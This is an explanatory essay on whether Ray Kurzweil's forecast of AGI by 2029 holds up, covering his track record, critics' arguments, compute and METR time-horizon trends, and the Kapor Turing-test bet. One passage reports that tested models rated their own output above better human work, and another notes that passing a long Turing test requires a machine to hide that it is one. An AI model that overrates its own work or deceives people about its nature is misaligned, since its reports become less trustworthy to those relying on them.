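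Clearer wording would not remove all the disagreement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes a panel that graded an older list of short technical forecasts for the year 2000, ranging from uses of lasers to human hibernation. The panelists still differed greatly over how many had come true.

### Software, hardware and virtual reality

Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. He expected that in 2019 people would often prefer virtual encounters to physical ones, even when the other person was nearby.

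His record on hardware is mixed. He predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and he marks this as correct because a graphics card costing about $500 had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion. That seems fair, and it agrees with his price formula, which gives about 0.6 trillion for that year. If graphics cards count, the curve was still on schedule in 2009 and fell behind later. He wrongly expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, when manufacturers still used silicon. The volunteers disagreed more about his prediction that electronic memory would have "fully replaced" rotating disks by 2019 than about almost any other.

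Kurzweil was right about where AI software was going, but his predictions were mostly too early, by about ten years. Of the 17 predictions for 2009 that he himself marked partially correct, at least seven concern speech recognition, synthetic voices, or programs that converse or teach. One of the three he marked wrong is about dictation. But these predictions aged better than those about virtual reality. A commenter on Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that accurate speech recognition and everyday translation apps had arrived within the previous few years, and that nobody would have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time.

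He has also predicted a date that was slightly too late. His 1990 book predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

### The missing baseline

Armstrong argues that even 30% is much better than chance, since the predictions were specific claims and not yes-or-no questions. He also credits Kurzweil with publishing dated predictions when most forecasters don't, and suspects that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse. This defence is reasonable, since few people in 1999 would have written a list that graders marked true or leaning true 30% to 42% of the time ten years later. But nobody knows the chance rate for such a list, so it's hard to say how good that result is. A proper test would have been to ask other people in 1999 which of Kurzweil's predictions they believed, and then compare their answers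 with his.

Luu graded several other forecasters in roughly the same way. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% is ordinary for the group. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who made predictions about his own industry, scored 50%. Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, which biases the comparison in Yegge's favour. Still, it suggests that detailed knowledge of a field helps more than a general law of progress.

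Self-assessments can't provide the baseline. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reports grading his own team's forecasts from the 1990s and finding 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. The 88% total is close to Kurzweil's 86%, but the similarity may reflect how futurists grade themselves more than how well they forecast.

### What the record implies for 2029

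A forecaster's track record matters more than usual for AGI because nobody can test a model of how AGI will arrive until it does. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies in how to judge such forecasts.

When Kurzweil is wrong, it is mostly because he expects things too soon. His predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, although different volunteers graded the two sets. He has also pushed back some of his dates, though not his date for AGI. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and that by 2016 he had moved this to 2029.

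Readers of Armstrong's second assessment suggested two simple corrections. If Kurzweil is always about ten years early, his forecast for 2029 moves to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date moves to 2059. Nobody has regraded the old predictions at later dates to test these corrections.

There is also good reason not to apply these corrections directly to AGI, since most of the graded predictions are about which products people would buy and how they would use them. A technology can work for years before people adopt it. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019, which became true only in 2020, because of the pandemic and not because of any advance in video calls. The 2029 forecast, by contrast, is about what a machine will be able to do. The record contains only a few such predictions, and their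 errors vary widely. A computer beat the world chess champion a year earlier than he predicted, a supercomputer reached his estimate of the brain's speed about three years late, and good speech recognition arrived about ten years late. Using his 2001 estimate of the brain's speed, a $1,000 computer that fast is later still.

In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that he would lose his bet with Kapor if this happened, but he would still call his forecast "essentially correct". He seems to draw the line at a delay of less than ten years, because when he graded his predictions for 2009, he judged intelligent roads to be about ten years off and counted them as wrong. By the same standard, AGI in 2033 would count as a success, but AGI in 2039 would not.

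## Whether cheap computing brings AGI by 2029

In 2012, seventeen years before Kurzweil's date for AGI, a supercomputer reached the speed he had estimated for the brain in 2001. Hardware that fast was still expensive, and nobody had a program that would make it intelligent. Critics of the forecast have concentrated on the missing software.

### The complexity brake

The best-known case against Kurzweil comes from Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) agree that hardware can improve very quickly but deny that software improves along with it. They dispute Kurzweil's 2045 date, but their argument applies even more strongly to 2029.

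AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three possible ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain scientifically in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expect none of these to succeed by 2045. Scientific understanding runs into what they call the complexity brake, which means that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each step is harder than the last, the opposite of accelerating returns. Copying a brain doesn't avoid this problem, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how the parts work together, just as a complete anatomy of a bird doesn't explain how it flies. They doubted the from-scratch approach because they thought the AI programs of 2011 were too narrow and brittle to lead to general intelligence.

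Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen a week later in *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the 2005 book, written to address such criticisms. He answered the claim that software lags behind by citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for another 43,000. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that engineers don't need to model every detail. To build an artificial pancreas, they would work out what one type of cell does and reproduce its function many times over. He expected the same approach to work for the brain, whose regions repeat similar circuits.

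The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips. But mathematicians had already defined that problem exactly and could tell when they had solved it, and nobody had a definition like that for a mind. Repeated circuits help only once somebody knows what a single circuit computes. Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about the pace of brain science. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Kurzweil's figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is roughly 700,000 times as large.

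### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objects to using the brain as a yardstick at all. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary dialogues. In the first, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power is close to Kurzweil's latest, forecasts strong AI for about 2010.

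Yudkowsky's main example is energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. He argues that the same holds for computation. A program that thinks might need far more or far fewer calculations than a brain, depending on how well its designers understand what they are doing, and that understanding changes over time. A more accurate count of the brain's calculations would therefore not help predict when AGI will arrive.

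Yudkowsky was arguing mainly against a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and when somebody could afford it. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner, but treated this as a separate disagreement.

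So far the dates support him. Moravec's date was too early, and Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Alexander also credits her report with correctly predicting that more computation would keep producing better AI, which many of its critics doubted. An estimate of the brain's computing power can show that some arrangement of roughly that much computing is enough for intelligence, but not when people will find one.

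### How the software arrived

In 2011 both Kurzweil and his critics thought the brain was the most likely source of the software. Advanced AI instead came from neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. A network starts with random connection strengths. A training program gives it a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this trillions of times. The engineers don't need to know how a person understands a sentence, and they still only partly understand how the finished network does it.

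Allen and Greaves wrote that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition," nobody could create the software. This part of their argument has aged worst. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience correctly, but it did not slow a method that uses so little neuroscience. Kurzweil's expected route also failed, since no brain scan contributed to today's leading models.

Kurzweil's 2024 explanation is largely right that neural networks became practical when hardware was cheap enough. Researchers had known the basic idea for decades, and networks improved greatly when they had more computation and data. After 2011, the price of computing alone was a better guide to what followed than brain science alone.

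Cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the growth in AI training computation, though. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, it would grow about 750,000-fold in nine years. Nvidia's chips became about 37 times as cost-effective in the nine years from 2016 to 2025. That leaves a factor of roughly 20,000 for larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, lower prices account for little more than a quarter of the growth.

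$1,000 is also the wrong budget to watch because training an AI model takes far more computing than that buys. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ operations. AI chips worth $1,000 at the end of 2025 would need about 3,600 years to do that work, even at their peak speed. But hardware that matches Kurzweil's 2001 figure for the brain costs only about $114,000 at those prices, which any AI company can afford many times over. The delay in getting such hardware down to $1,000 therefore doesn't rule out AGI in 2029. It mostly affects how many people could afford to run an AGI.

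Kurzweil's hardware date comes from the price curve alone, although his 2001 model does include a term for growth in spending. The distinction between prices and spending matters for the next few years because companies can't multiply their budgets indefinitely. If spending levelled off and nothing else changed, the computation used in training runs would grow by about half each year instead of more than quadrupling.

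### Extrapolating abilities instead of prices

Forecasters can now extrapolate what AI systems do, where Kurzweil had only the cost of their hardware. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. If d is the time a task takes a person and h is the agent's horizon, the fitted curve has the form

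P(success) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When d equals h, the probability is one half.

The horizon has grown exponentially. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. However, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test these models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

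METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that the earlier plot had horizons doubling every four months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time averaged roughly seven months. The twelve-hour horizon of February 2026 would grow to about 20 working years by the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, but to less than eight working months if it doubled every seven.

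Kurzweil's method and METR's rely on different assumptions. Kurzweil has to assume that prices will keep falling on schedule, that his brain estimate is the right threshold, and that software will be ready soon after the hardware. Extrapolating METR's time horizons requires no theory of the brain, and the measured trend already combines the effects of cheaper chips, larger budgets, and better algorithms. But it does require assuming that whatever has driven the trend will continue and that the tasks represent the work people care about. The extrapolation also has no natural end point, because the data don't show whether AGI corresponds to a horizon of a month or a decade.

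METR's trend is a more reliable guide to how fast AI time horizons are growing than to how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but with a four-month doubling time, that is only about five months of progress. Kurzweil used the same reasoning to dismiss errors in his brain estimate, and it works better here because the curve is so steep.

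The time horizon is a less uniform measure of progress than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Price-performance doesn't have this problem, although people disagree about what counts as a calculation.

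A larger doubt is whether horizons measured on tidy tasks apply to ordinary work. METR's human testers come to each task with no background, as a new employee would, and a computer can usually check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own internal work. For the same models at 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimates the METR-style horizons from an index of benchmark scores, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but such errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. A constant ratio of 33 would delay the forecast by only about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

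Models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to find and correct these faults.

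### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's own standard for 2029 is the Turing test. In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet him that no computer would pass it by the end of 2029, and *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the stake as $10,000. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours exchanging text with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins as soon as a machine passes, and Kapor wins if none has passed by the deadline.

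Shorter Turing tests are no longer very difficult for language models. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it only 36% of the time. The model's success depended heavily on the persona, and participants had only five minutes to see through it.

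Kurzweil doesn't accept short tests either. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he did not think 15 minutes would be enough. Two hours with a determined judge gives a machine far more chances to contradict itself or forget what it has said. Kapor originally argued that a machine could not learn from reading what people learn by having bodies and feelings. That argument now looks weak, because models have learned from text to talk convincingly about experiences they never had.

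A failure under these rules would not necessarily mean that AGI did not exist. To pass, a machine has to hide how fast it works and how much it knows, and AI companies generally train their assistants to admit that they are machines. A company could therefore have a system that outperforms most professionals but no entrant ready for Kapor's test.

### Where the 2029 date stands

Kurzweil has also set a much more demanding standard for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports it as AI that can do everything any human being can do. In a 2024 interview with the *Observer*, he repeated the 2029 date but said AI might need a few more years to match people at a few of the highest skills, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. That allowance means he could count the forecast as correct even if a stricter judge considered it late.

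Current forecasts vary widely, partly because forecasters set different standards. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which puts 2029 near the early end, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect the present approach to AI to fail. He notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky once gave even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. Kurzweil said in the 2022 interview that AI experts now basically agreed with him, but he was talking about when a machine would pass the Turing test.

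Whether AGI arrives by 2029 depends heavily on whether progress in fields with checkable answers carries over to other work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rapid gains in mathematics may therefore be a poor predictor of progress in the kinds of judgment that models lack.

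The case for an early date rests increasingly on AI's contribution to its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR study that estimates Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Kurzweil described this feedback in 2001, and it is clearer in METR's findings than in chip prices. However, the published report is heavily redacted and covers a short period at one company.

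As of late 2026, 2029 is a reasonable date for a machine that can pass a long text-based Turing test, and such a machine may even come sooner. For AI that does every desk job as well as a very good professional, 2029 is near the early end of the current range of forecasts, but nobody can dismiss it the way Allen and Greaves did in 2011. If AGI must do everything that people can do, including physical work, 2029 is probably too early.
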